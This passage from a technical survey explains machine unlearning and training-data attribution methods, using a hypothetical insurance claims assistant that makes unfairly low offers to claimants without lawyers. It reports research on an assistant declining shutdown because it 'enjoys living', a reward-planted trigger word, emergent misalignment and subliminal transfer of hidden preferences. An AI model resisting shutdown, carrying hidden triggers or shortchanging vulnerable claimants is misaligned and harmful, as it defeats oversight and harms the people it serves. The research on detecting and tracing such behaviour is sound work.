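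These are good results for removing an ability, but they are little evidence that UnCLe removes the influence of data, because the second term in the unlearning formula keeps the classifiers for all other tasks unchanged. If training on A influenced the classifier for B, UnCLe preserves that influence. Adhikari and colleagues also tested leaving the hypernetwork alone and replacing only the removed task's code with a random one. The resulting classifiers still scored 81% on the removed tasks in a set of five small image collections, so most of what the system had learned about those tasks was in the shared weights.

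UnCLe also removes only whole tasks, so the insurer would have to delete everything the assistant learned about car accidents to remove the doctors' letters.

### When the removed material has no weights of its own

In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) work on individual weights instead. When a deletion request arrives, their method scores every weight twice, once on a sample of the data to keep and once on the data to delete. The score is the average squared gradient of the error, which is large if a small change in the weight would affect the model's answers on that data. The method divides the two scores by separate cut-offs, so that a value above 1 means the weight is important for that data, and then sorts the weights into four zones.

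| Zone | Which weights | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Important mainly for the data to keep | The method freezes them |
| B | Important mainly for the data to delete | It resets them to fresh random values |
| C | Important for both, with neither clearly ahead | It changes them to increase the error on the deleted data |
| D | Important for neither | They stay free to learn the next task |

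The changes in zone C must not make the model worse on the data it should keep. The method takes the direction that raises the error on the deleted data and subtracts the part that lies along the gradient for the kept data. For a model with two weights, if the direction is (3, 4) and the gradient is (1, 0), only (0, 4) remains. This protects performance on the kept data only when the steps are small. Afterwards, the method repairs accidental damage by using a frozen copy of the model from before the deletion as a teacher, with the deleted classes removed from the copy's outputs.

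Resetting zone B is the cleanest part of the design, but zone B held only 0.06% of the weights on all three benchmarks in the study. About 90% of the weights were spare. The material to be deleted was mostly in the contested zone, so the method depends on the more delicate of its two operations.

On CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, Vahedifar and colleagues had two networks unlearn a subclass, meaning one kind of picture within a broader class that the networks were to keep. Afterwards the networks still recognised 50% and 74% of the deleted pictures, compared with 23% to 24% for a retrained model. A subclass uses nearly the same weights as its parent class, so the scores cannot separate them. The insurer's request is similar, because the letters are part of the car accident files and resemble the rest.

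Accuracy on deleted data is evidently a poor guide to whether traces of the data remain. After individual pictures were deleted, one network still classified 95.6% of them correctly, compared with 69.5% for a retrained model. Yet an attack designed to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one, picture by picture, scored 55 on a scale where 50 is guessing. The rival method SalUn came much closer to the retrained model in accuracy, at 74.9%, but the attack scored 89 against it. On recordings of hand movements from 20 people, where each person's data is nearly unique, no method came within 20 points of the retrained model on this attack.

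The method performs respectably at continual learning but forgets a good deal. On CIFAR-100, split into tasks learned in sequence, it ranked third among the methods compared, with 85.4% accuracy, when the test revealed which task each image belonged to. When it had to classify images among all the classes seen so far, it reached 33.2%, close to the best result of 34.3%, but its accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped by 52 points since it learned them.

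Vahedifar and colleagues expect later training to help with deletion, though they say this is not guaranteed, because new tasks overwrite the cleared weights and ordinary forgetting erodes what remains. Adhikari's group, however, observed removed tasks recovering during later training. Which of these happens probably depends on how similar the new task is to the removed one. If so, training on travel claims is riskier for the insurer than training on the office's holiday schedule, because travel claims also include injuries and doctors' letters. Deleted information can also return through the teacher, which learned from the deleted data. As the researchers acknowledge, its relative scores for the remaining classes still reflect that data.

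### Deletion requests in a row

Removals can also undo one another with no new learning in between. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed five kinds of object, one after another, from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. When they used gradient ascent on the larger of two versions, its accuracy on the objects it was supposed to keep fell from 71.7% to 70.0% after the first request, then to 65.0%, 43.8%, 23.4% and 6.0%. An operator who checked only after the first removal would have missed most of this decline.

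The most dramatic return in these experiments is probably an artefact. Under a method called LIP, the smaller version's accuracy on the first removed object went from 0% after its removal to 74% after the fifth request, above the original 64%. By then the model recognised only 0.01% of the pictures it was meant to keep, so it was most likely giving the first object's name to nearly everything.

A milder case is more convincing. Lin and colleagues represent each deletion as a list of changes to the weights. They train a copy of the original model further on the data to be deleted, record how the weights change, and reverse those changes. When they simply averaged these lists, accuracy on the first removed object stayed at 0% for three requests, then rose to 4% after the fourth and 16% after the fifth. Accuracy on the kept objects was still about 58%, so the model still worked, and part of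 what it had lost had returned. The lists changed some weights in opposite directions, so those changes cancelled out.

CATA resolves conflicts between requests one weight at a time. Suppose three requests would change a weight by −3, −1 and +2. The sum is negative, so CATA drops the +2 and averages the other two, giving −2, whereas a plain average of all three would give about −0.7. CATA then scales the combined changes by 0.7 and applies them to the original model. In the smaller version, accuracy on the first four removed objects stayed at 0% to the end, and accuracy on the fifth finished at 2%. Accuracy on the kept objects fell from 59.4% to 54.3%. In the larger version, accuracy on the kept objects fell by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on one removed object rose from 0% to 8%.

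CATA always starts again from the original model and combines the requests symmetrically, so their order does not affect the result. This avoids the problem of the one-number model, but it suits a system that only deletes. If the insurer goes back to S_0 for each request, it loses B and C and has to add them again. It must also keep the original model, which still contains what it learned from the deleted data, and a record for each request of how that data changes the weights. Somebody who applied such a record in reverse would strengthen the knowledge that the insurer had promised to delete.

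In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) cite earlier studies that report the same two problems, the return of removed knowledge and the gradual loss of general ability, and avoid both by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their system groups the texts in a deletion request by topic and uses a language model to write one refusal rule for each group, such as a rule against instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological agents. It then discards the texts and keeps the rules, along with a numerical summary of each topic. The system measures how close each new question is to the stored topics and answers distant questions normally. For close ones, it uses a language model to apply the relevant rules and determine whether to refuse.

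New requests only add rules to the list, so they cannot weaken earlier requests, and their order does not affect the final list. The operator can reverse a deletion by removing its rules. After requests covering hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn, the system, running on Qwen3-14B, refused 94% to 96% of the questions on these subjects. It also refused 3.3% of the questions in a general knowledge exam. A simpler filter, which asks the model whether a question belongs to a forbidden field, refused 47% to 76% of the questions on the hazardous subjects and wrongly refused 28% of the exam questions.

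ICCU leaves everything the model learned in the weights, so it does not remove the doctors' letters. Anyone who can run the model without the filter can access what it memorised. A refusal rule would not fix the low offers either. The insurer wants the assistant to keep answering claimants who have no lawyer and to offer them a fair amount, which a list of forbidden topics cannot achieve.

The advantage in stability also depends on the model that applies the rules staying the same, as it did in these tests. The insurer's assistant would read the rules itself and keep learning. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, harmless training weakened built-in refusals. Such training could also change how the assistant applies a rule, even if nobody has edited the rule's text.

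## How can a behaviour be attributed to an earlier training episode?

The low offer to the woman with the flooded kitchen came from S_4, and the insurer suspects episode A, the car accident files. New tests on S_4 could confirm that the assistant offers less to claimants without a lawyer, but they would not show whether it learned this from A, B or C.

Attribution compares the assistant that exists with one that never went through the episode. Let *f* be a number that measures the behaviour, here the average gap between offers to claimants with and without a lawyer on otherwise identical claims. The effect of an episode E is then

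effect of E = (average of *f* with E) − (average of *f* without E)

Both averages are over the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. When E is a single training example, statisticians call the comparison leave-one-out.

The averaging matters because chance alone can produce large differences, as it did when Fraser and colleagues changed only the random seed. Suppose that seeds make the gap in offers vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that A's true effect is 2 points. With R training runs on each side, the margin of error is about 2 · 4 · √(2/R), which falls to 2 points only when R reaches 32, so the auditor would need 64 runs to detect the effect of one episode. The effect of a single example is even harder to detect. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work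 in which the noise from retraining often hid the effect of removing one example.

An average also doesn't quite answer the claimant's question, because her offer came from one particular run and the average describes A's effect across assistants trained in this way.

Retraining requires a new run for each suspected source of the behaviour, whether that is A, C or one batch of letters within A. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate each source's effect from the original run.

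### Why the log gives the wrong answer

Ordinary gradient descent moved the one-number model from 0 to 2 on a target of 4, then from 2 to 5 on a target of 8. The step size η was 0.5, and the loss was half the squared distance to the target.

Training on A and then B gives a final value of 5, and training on B alone gives 4, so A's effect on the final value is +1. Subtracting A's logged step of +2 from the final value would give 3, which is wrong because the size of B's step depends on where it starts. B moves the number by 3 when it starts from 2, but by 4 when it starts from 0, so without A, B's larger step makes up half of the 2 that A added.

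The effects of the two episodes also don't add up to the total change. Without B the number would be 2, so B's effect is +3. A's effect is +1, so the two effects sum to 4, but the episodes together moved the number by 5. If an auditor tries to assign each episode a share of a behaviour, the shares will generally add up to more or less than the whole. Most attribution methods nevertheless estimate the effect of a group of examples by adding up the effects of its members.

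### Influence functions

The best-known shortcut works out how the final weights would shift if one example counted for slightly less. Suppose that training minimises the total loss on N examples, and that example *m* has an importance *q*, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if somebody removes the example. At the minimum, the gradients cancel out:

(sum of ∇L_i over the other examples) + q · ∇L_m = 0

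If *q* changes a little, the weights θ have to move so that the sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to *q* at *q* = 1 gives

N · H · dθ/dq + ∇L_m = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, or equivalently how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for dθ/dq and then reducing *q* from 1 to 0 gives the influence function's estimate:

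(θ without *m*) − θ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L_m

Multiplying this by ∇f, the gradient of the behaviour, gives the change in *f*. To get the change for a whole episode, the auditor adds up the results for its examples.

The formula only works for a behaviour that has a gradient, and a judgement that an offer is unfair doesn't have one. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a workaround in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution. The model writes several answers to each prompt, an AI judge scores how strongly each answer shows the behaviour, and the calculation uses the gradient that makes high-scoring answers more likely.

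The assumptions are harder to avoid. The derivation assumes that a single setting of the weights minimises the training loss and that training has reached it. The order of the examples does not affect the result, because the training loss is a sum over examples. The method works well when these conditions hold. Bae and colleagues applied it to linear models at their exact optimum, and its predictions correlated strongly with the results of retraining, even when only one example was removed.

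Neural networks rarely meet the conditions. Their loss hardly curves in many directions, so H has no usable inverse unless practitioners add a small constant to it, called damping. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. When a model is trained in stages, practitioners usually pool the data from all of them. Bae and colleagues point out that this treats the final weights as optimal for the data from every stage, although catastrophic forgetting often means they are no longer optimal for the earlier data.

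In the one-number model, the formula gets the direction of A's effect wrong. Pooling A and B gives N = 2 and H = 1. At the final value of 5, A's gradient is 5 − 4 = 1, so the formula predicts that removing A would raise the number by 0.5. Removing A actually lowers it by 1. The formula describes a model that trains on A and B together until it settles at 6, halfway between the targets. Without A, that model would settle at 8, so including A lowers its final value. The insurer's model started at 0 and took one step towards each target, so A's step raised its final value. If the number were the gap in offers, the auditor would conclude that A had narrowed the gap when it had widened it.

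### Following an update through later training

A more faithful approach, unrolling, goes through the training run step by step. A training step has the form

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η · ∇L(θ_k)

Suppose that the weights before this step had differed by a small amount *d*. The gradient would then have differed by about H*d*, so the difference after the step is *d* − ηH*d*, or (I − ηH)*d*, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves *d* as it is. Every later step multiplies the difference again. If an episode's own update to the weights was *u*, its effect on the final weights is approximately

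(I − ηH_last) · … · (I − ηH_next) · *u*

In the one-number model, H is 1 and η is 0.5, so each later step halves the effect. A's update of +2 becomes +1 after B. This result is exactly right only because the curvature never changes and A appears once.

With more than one weight, an effect can fade in one direction and persist in another. With η still at 0.5, a difference in a direction with a curvature of 1 practically disappears after 100 later steps, while 61% of a difference in a direction with a curvature of 0.01 remains. The age of an episode is therefore a poor guide to how much of its effect remains.

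An attempt at unlearning can make an earlier effect grow. Gradient ascent adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, so its factor is (I + ηH), which exceeds 1 wherever the loss curves upwards. The exact reversal of an A step doubles any earlier difference. Applied to the four steps of the claims assistant, with a target of 16 for C, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Number with A | Number without A | A's effect |
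|---|---|---|---|
| Learn A | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Learn B | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Reverse A | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Learn C | 11 | 10 | +1 |

The attempt to remove A doubled its effect, and training on C then halved it. An auditor who checked only that the insurer had run an unlearning step would have missed this.

The immediate effect of an update, before any later training, has a simple form. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, express the effect of learning from one piece of text on the model's confidence in another as

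η · ⟨gradient for the first text, gradient for the second text⟩

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. If the result is positive, learning the first text makes the second more likely, and if it is negative, the model partly forgets the second. Ren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In a "collision", one or a few updates conflict strongly with something the model already does. In "erosion", many updates each conflict with it slightly, and the small losses accumulate. After a collision, an auditor could find the example that weakened the assistant's fairness. After erosion, no single example would stand out, even if the episode as a whole was responsible. This is one reason to attribute behaviour to episodes as well as to examples.

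Exact unrolling takes a lot of computing resources because it requires the weights at every training step. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done it on a network with more than 300,000 weights. Newer software saves only some of the training states and recomputes the rest, which makes exact unrolling possible on much larger models.

### SOURCE: unrolling from a few checkpoints

Bae and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, replaces the thousands of factors with a few averages. For one training example it works as follows.

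1. Divide the training run into segments. These can be the actual stages of training or, within one long stage, its early, middle and late parts. Most of the experiments used six checkpoints in total.
2. Within each segment, average the example's gradient and the Hessian over the checkpoints, and treat these averages, *g* and H, as constant for the whole segment. An approximation that handles each layer of the network separately keeps the Hessian manageable.
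3. Work out how removing the example would change the weights at the end of its own segment. Each time the example appears, it pushes the weights, and the steps that follow shrink the push. For K steps of average size η, the total comes to r = (1/N) · (I − e^(−ηKH)) · H⁻¹ · *g*.
4. Carry this change through each later segment by multiplying it by e^(−ηKH), calculated with that segment's own averages. This one factor stands in for K separate factors of the form (I − ηH).
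5. Multiply the result by ∇f to get the change in behaviour.

The formula in step 3 also shows when influence functions are good enough. If training runs long enough on one dataset, the exponential shrinks towards zero in directions where the loss curves upwards, leaving (1/N) · H⁻¹ · *g*, the influence formula with an averaged gradient.

SOURCE is less accurate when the gradient changes within a segment, because it assumes the gradient is constant there. In the one-number model, it estimates A's effect at +0.95, close to the true +1, if the checkpoint for A's segment comes from just before A's step. If the checkpoint comes from just after the step, the estimate is only +0.48, because A's gradient has halved by then. This is a harsh test, since a single step covers half the distance to the target, and steps in real training are much smaller. But Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and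 curvature can also change drastically during the pre-training of a large model. Using more segments can reduce this error but takes more computation.

### Checking the estimates against retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw, say, 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data. They retrain the model on each subset with several random seeds and average its behaviour over the seeds. They then predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured behaviour, which is 1 if the two rankings of the subsets are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

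For models trained in two stages, Bae and colleagues ran this test on two sets of pictures. A three-layer network first learned handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, first learned to recognise objects in cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then in paintings. They asked how the first stage's data affected the final model's answers on the kind of picture used in the second stage. This is similar to asking how car accident files affect a model's answers on water damage claims. With 100 subsets and 20 seeds for each, one test takes 2,000 training runs.

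SOURCE did well on both tests. Across these and two others on models that had trained only briefly, its estimate from a single training run typically beat the rival methods' estimates averaged over ten runs. The rivals included influence functions, for which the researchers had to pool the two stages. However, all the networks in the study were small, ranging from 560,000 to no more than 120 million weights.

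In a single-stage test of accuracy on pictures of clothing, SOURCE scored 0.46 and influence functions 0.30 using one training run. Two older methods did worse. TracIn, which adds up an example's immediate effects at several checkpoints, scored 0.20, and Hydra, which treats the curvature as zero, scored 0.16. Neither accounts for later steps shrinking an effect, so in the one-number model both give +2, the same mistake as subtracting the log entry. Averaging over ten runs raised SOURCE to 0.53. That is useful for finding suspects among thousands of examples, but the estimate for any one of them could easily be wrong. Exact unrolling can be much more accurate. On the small language model GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues measured 0.98 for exact unrolling and 0.39 for SOURCE.

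A high score does not show that a method can accurately estimate the effect of removing a whole episode. The score compares only the order, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too small could still score a perfect 1. It would correctly rank the files that widened the gap in offers, but the auditor could learn almost nothing from it about whether A widened the gap by £50 or £500. The test also removes random halves of the data, each containing a bit of everything. Removing an entire episode is a bigger and more lopsided change, and the straight-line approximation behind these methods becomes less accurate as the change grows.

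Bae and colleagues' other test is closer to the auditor's question. They took 100 pictures that a model classified correctly. For each picture and each method, they removed the training examples that the method ranked as most helpful, then retrained the model. If the new model gets the picture wrong, those examples made the difference. SOURCE found such examples more reliably than the other methods, and its advantage was larger in the two-stage test on rotated digits. The insurer could run the same kind of test on a modest budget by using an estimate to pick the few hundred most suspicious files in A, retraining without them, and checking whether the gap closes.

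### When the same data helps and then harms

The methods described so far give each training example a single total influence score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that this total hides when the example mattered. They trained a small two-layer network to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

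Training on the dog example improved the network's performance on the sparrow while the network was learning what animals have in common, but worsened it once the network began to separate mammals from birds. The example's influence peaked each time the network began to learn a new distinction.

To measure this, Lee and colleagues take a checkpoint and sample many slightly different settings of the weights around it. For each setting, they record the loss on the dog and on the sparrow. If settings that do better on one also do better on the other, extra training on the dog should help with the sparrow. The influence is the covariance of the two losses with its sign reversed, so a negative value means the dog helps. This method requires no inverse Hessian and works at any point in training, even far from a minimum.

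The same definition explains the peaks. Suppose that a share *p* of the sampled settings already makes a new distinction, and the rest do not. The covariance then contains the term

p · (1 − p) · (difference in the dog's loss) · (difference in the sparrow's loss)

where each difference is between the two groups of settings. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the groups are equal and only about 0.05 when *p* is 5% or 95%, so the term is largest in the middle of the change. It is positive if the new distinction moves both losses in the same direction and negative if it moves them in opposite directions, which is how the influence can change sign.

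Lee and colleagues checked the curves by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training. The curves showed the same pattern as the retraining results, and a separate mathematical derivation also agreed. The match with retraining is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published curves use the sampling settings that agreed best with the retraining results. In a second check, they removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points. Removing it around pass 3,000 made the network worse on the cat, and removing it around pass 6,000 made the network better. They measured the difference only during each gap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. A 3-million-parameter language model provides some evidence of lasting effects. Giving repeated patterns extra weight for 500 steps sped up the model's learning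 of a copying skill when done late, and delayed or prevented that learning when done early.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that opposing influences may cancel out in methods that add up contributions over a whole run. This can happen in the one-number model. Suppose that the insurer trains on A, then on B, and then on A again as a refresher. The number goes from 0 to 2 to 5 to 4.5. Without the first round of A it would end at 4, so that round's effect is +0.5. Without the second it would end at 5, so the second round's effect is −0.5. Unrolling therefore gives A a total of zero, as if the files had made no difference. Yet without either round the number would end at 4, so together they raised it by 0.5. The total is wrong because the second round lowered the number only because the first had helped to raise it. An auditor who attributed each round separately would at least see that both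 had an effect.

### Records for each method

The table compares the methods on the original sequence, A and then B.

| Method | Estimate of A's effect (true value +1) | Records required |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without A | +1 | The state before A, the later data in order, and the training code and settings |
| Subtracting the logged update | +2 | The weights before and after A |
| Influence functions | −0.5 | The final weights and the data from all episodes |
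| Unrolling | +1 | The data in order, the step sizes, and every intermediate state or the means to recompute it |
| SOURCE | +0.95 or +0.48 | A few checkpoints per stage, the data, the step sizes, the number of steps and the optimiser's scaling of each weight |
| Stagewise attribution | A curve over time | Checkpoints throughout training and the examples to compare |

The insurer bought its base model, so it probably has no checkpoints from the original training. Quirke and colleagues note that when a model's maker publishes only the final weights, unrolling and SOURCE can cover only the user's own fine-tuning. The auditor could use these methods to trace the low offers to A, B or C, but not to something the developer put in years earlier.

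Influence functions, unrolling and SOURCE all need the gradients of A's examples, which cannot be computed without the examples themselves. If the insurer has destroyed the doctors' letters, as it should have, the auditor cannot use these methods to measure the letters' effect. The auditor can still retrain without A, because that does not require the letters, but can compare the result only with the existing run.

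The calculations also hold the later data fixed, although without A the staff would have corrected different drafts in B. Suppose the corrections depend on the drafts, so that B's target is 7 plus half the draft's value. With A, the drafts are at 2 and the target is 8, as before. Without A, the drafts would be at 0, the target would be 7, and the number would end at 3.5. A's full effect is therefore +1.5, but unrolling with the recorded corrections gives only +1. Attribution is also difficult for models that learn from their own attempts at a task. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) could identify the training steps that had changed the model, but not the attempts that carried the behaviour.

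## How well does attribution work on large models and on learning from interaction?

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks with no more than 120 million weights. The insurer's assistant, a general-purpose language model, probably has many times that number, so attribution takes a lot of computation. The assistant also learned part of its behaviour from corrections to its own drafts, which makes the attribution estimates less reliable.

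### Influence functions on 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion parameters, or weights. Earlier work had reached models with 300 million.

One obstacle was the size of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the loss's curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. The researchers used an approximation, EK-FAC, that treats each layer separately. It approximates the layer's Hessian using two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals at its outputs, plus one correction for each weight. For the example layer, this takes about three million numbers.

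The training data were a bigger obstacle. The method needs a gradient for every text that might be responsible. For each question, computing these gradients for the whole pre-training collection would take as much compute as pre-training itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of it. For some questions, they kept the 10,000 texts that best matched the question's wording. For others, they took an unfiltered sample and compressed the questions' gradients so that dozens of questions could share one pass through the data. Filtering by wording is risky because it discards texts that influenced the model through their ideas rather than their wording.

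In one example, an assistant declines to be shut down because it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts only shared short phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was spread across many texts, so an auditor should not expect to find a single document behind a typical behaviour.

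These results don't show that the assistant would have accepted the shutdown if the story had been missing from its training data. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers compared their estimates with a substitute. They took the finished model, trained it a little further on one text, and penalised any other change in its answers or weights. EK-FAC matched this substitute about as well as a much slower standard method did, but that is little evidence of what happens over a whole training run. They also studied pre-trained models, whereas the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant.

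Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and fine-tuning that had not clearly converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

### Predicting what retraining would do

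A later method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), avoids the approximations by unrolling training exactly, in reverse. It starts with the gradient of the behaviour at the end of training and goes back one step at a time, calculating how much each example in that step's batch contributed. One backward pass therefore covers every training example for one behaviour.

Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the order of the data and every other random choice, so their estimate describes one particular model, such as the assistant that handled the claim, instead of an average over many training runs.

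In the largest test of MAGIC, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on ordinary instructions. They removed random sets of 1% of the examples, retrained, and measured the model's error on exam questions. MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured results, while those of two rival methods, including EK-FAC, were no better than guesses. MAGIC also got the size of the changes about right.

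There are three main limits.

- **Cost.** Each question costs three to five times as much as training the model. The insurer can treat the average gap in offers as one question, but explaining 50 separate offers would cost at least 150 training runs.
- **Size of the removal.** Accuracy falls as the share of removed data grows, and it was noticeably lower at 20%. Episode A may be a third of everything the insurer trained on.
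- **Smooth training.** The estimates are useful only if a small change in the data causes a proportionate change in the result. Many standard training procedures need adjusting first. A simple fix is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into the training, but it then ignores the data from those steps.

### Finding the same words

Other tools search the training data for text that resembles the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

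The system is fast because it keeps an index of every position in the collection, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match for a passage, it looks up where the passage would belong in the index and checks the neighbouring entries. It then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds.

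Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret a match as a cause, or even as support for what the model wrote. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), for example, when OLMo gave moral judgements, 86% of the matching tokens were in its preliminary reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. For the insurer, such a tool might find the source of a polite opening sentence but not of the amount offered.

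Matching can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupted the match.

| Method | Tested on | Cost of one question | What an auditor can claim |
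|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning a model with 2 billion parameters | 3 to 5 training runs | Without these few files, this model's score would have changed by about this much |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Pre-trained models with up to 52 billion parameters | As much as pre-training, for a full search | These texts are worth testing by retraining |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens of training data | About 4.5 seconds | This wording appears in the training data |

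### When the model shapes its own data

All these methods treat the training data as fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so removing one round of training changes the data in every later round, as with Tab.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by looking at one round at a time. The popular training algorithm it studies collects a batch of attempts, trains on it for several steps, and then collects a new batch. The data are fixed within a round, so the researchers can score each record by how closely its gradient agrees with the gradient of the behaviour being explained. In a simple grid game, the most harmful records were those for which the algorithm had a badly wrong estimate of whether a move was good. Such a score would probably have helped Cursor's engineers when Composer was learning to issue invalid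 commands.

This "local" approach ignores a record's effects after its round ends. An auditor could use it to explain the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, but not how the system behaves today. The local score can also have the wrong sign. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found attempts that steadied the craft and looked harmful within their own round but improved the final model.

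Their method follows an effect across rounds. With one training step per round, a small difference *d* between two versions of the model develops as

d_t = (P_t + Q_t) · d_{t−1}

P_t is the factor from ordinary unrolling, I − ηH. Q_t is the extra change caused by the model collecting different data. In the one-number model, when B's target depended on the draft, P was 0.5 and Q was 0.25, so ordinary unrolling, which omits Q, gave +1 instead of A's full effect of +1.5. The relative error grows with each round. After five such rounds, the true effect is +0.47 and the estimate without Q is +0.06, almost eight times too small.

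In the experiments on real networks, Q hardly mattered. On two simulated walking robots, the method's predictions correlated with the results of retraining at 0.19 and 0.22, with or without Q. A simpler method that follows neither effect scored 0.06 and 0.14. But this test covered only two consecutive rounds. The mathematical argument that Q stays small also assumes that training steps shrink from round to round, and a product that has to keep adapting may keep them the same size. Liu and colleagues say that Q could dominate in other settings.

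A correlation of 0.2 is too weak to trace a behavior to a particular record, but it can help to choose training data. Discarding the attempts with the worst scores let training reach the same performance with 43% fewer attempts on average. In a test on a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, the same approach reduced toxic answers more than three times as fast as standard training.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some early answers that contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the trigger's success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers changed nothing. The rewarded answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour,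 and a good attribution method should have found them.

At first the methods seemed to succeed, since they picked out the rewarded answers more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behaviour, worked as well or better in two of three training runs. The rewards had made those steps large, so the methods had mostly detected where the model changed a lot. Scoring individual answers and correcting for their fluency gave results that depended on the run. For one model, the result changed when a fresh set of answers was generated from the same checkpoint. The gradient of the trigger word alone gave a more consistent signal, which suggests scoring words instead of whole answers. This is a single study of a small model, but any auditor could repeat its test against gradient size.

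### Harmful lessons in narrow or innocent data

An auditor with too little money for any of this might simply read the files. Two recent findings show why that can fail.

In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, training on a narrow kind of bad example changes a model's behaviour far outside that subject. *Concept Influence* (2026) used four such datasets: offensive opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and incorrect school mathematics. It measured whether the trained models became malicious or sycophantic in general. So if the insurer's assistant became harsher towards some claimants, the cause could be a batch of files that contain faulty repair estimates and never mention lawyers. Reinforcement learning can also amplify emergent misalignment, even when the rewards look harmless, according to Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), cited in *Which Rollout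 Taught It That?*.

At least a careful reader would notice that the repair estimates were wrong. Subliminal learning leaves nothing to notice. Cloud and colleagues, who published the finding in *Nature* in 2026, showed that one model can pass a preference to another through data that have no apparent connection with it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, used the same basic design:

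1. They train a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, such as dogs, and mention the animal in its instructions.
2. The teacher writes short lists of up to ten numbers. The researchers discard anything that breaks this format, including any mention of the animal.
3. They train a "student" model on the lists.
4. They ask the student 200 times for its favourite animal, and repeat the experiment with ten random seeds.

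The student names the teacher's animal more often than before. The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced it in eight new tasks, with 10,000 examples each, and Weckbecker and colleagues cite other work that found it in code, mathematical reasoning, and paraphrased text. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on number lists often became more likely to express either the teacher's trait or one close to it, so a test for only the teacher's exact trait could miss what was passed on.

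The insurer's assistant wrote the drafts used for B, so the habit of making low offers could have passed from A to B even through drafts where every amount was fair. Staff corrections may weaken such a signal, but the results on paraphrased text suggest that rewording is not a reliable safeguard.

### Do gradients find what readers miss?

Influence functions help trace emergent misalignment to training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to rank training examples and then retrained models on selected parts of the data. Models trained on high-ranking examples became misaligned more often than those trained on low-ranking ones. Selecting examples by how wrong and assertive they were, which a reader can judge, worked less well. The most influential examples differed between models, so the ranking cannot serve as a general list of dangerous texts. The researchers could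 not explain what made an example influential.

The results on subliminal learning are less consistent. Weckbecker and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on models with one, three and seven billion parameters, using three animals for each model. EK-FAC did best. For dogs and the three-billion-parameter model, training on the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest had the same effect as training on all of them. For elephants, EK-FAC separated the same model's data much less clearly.

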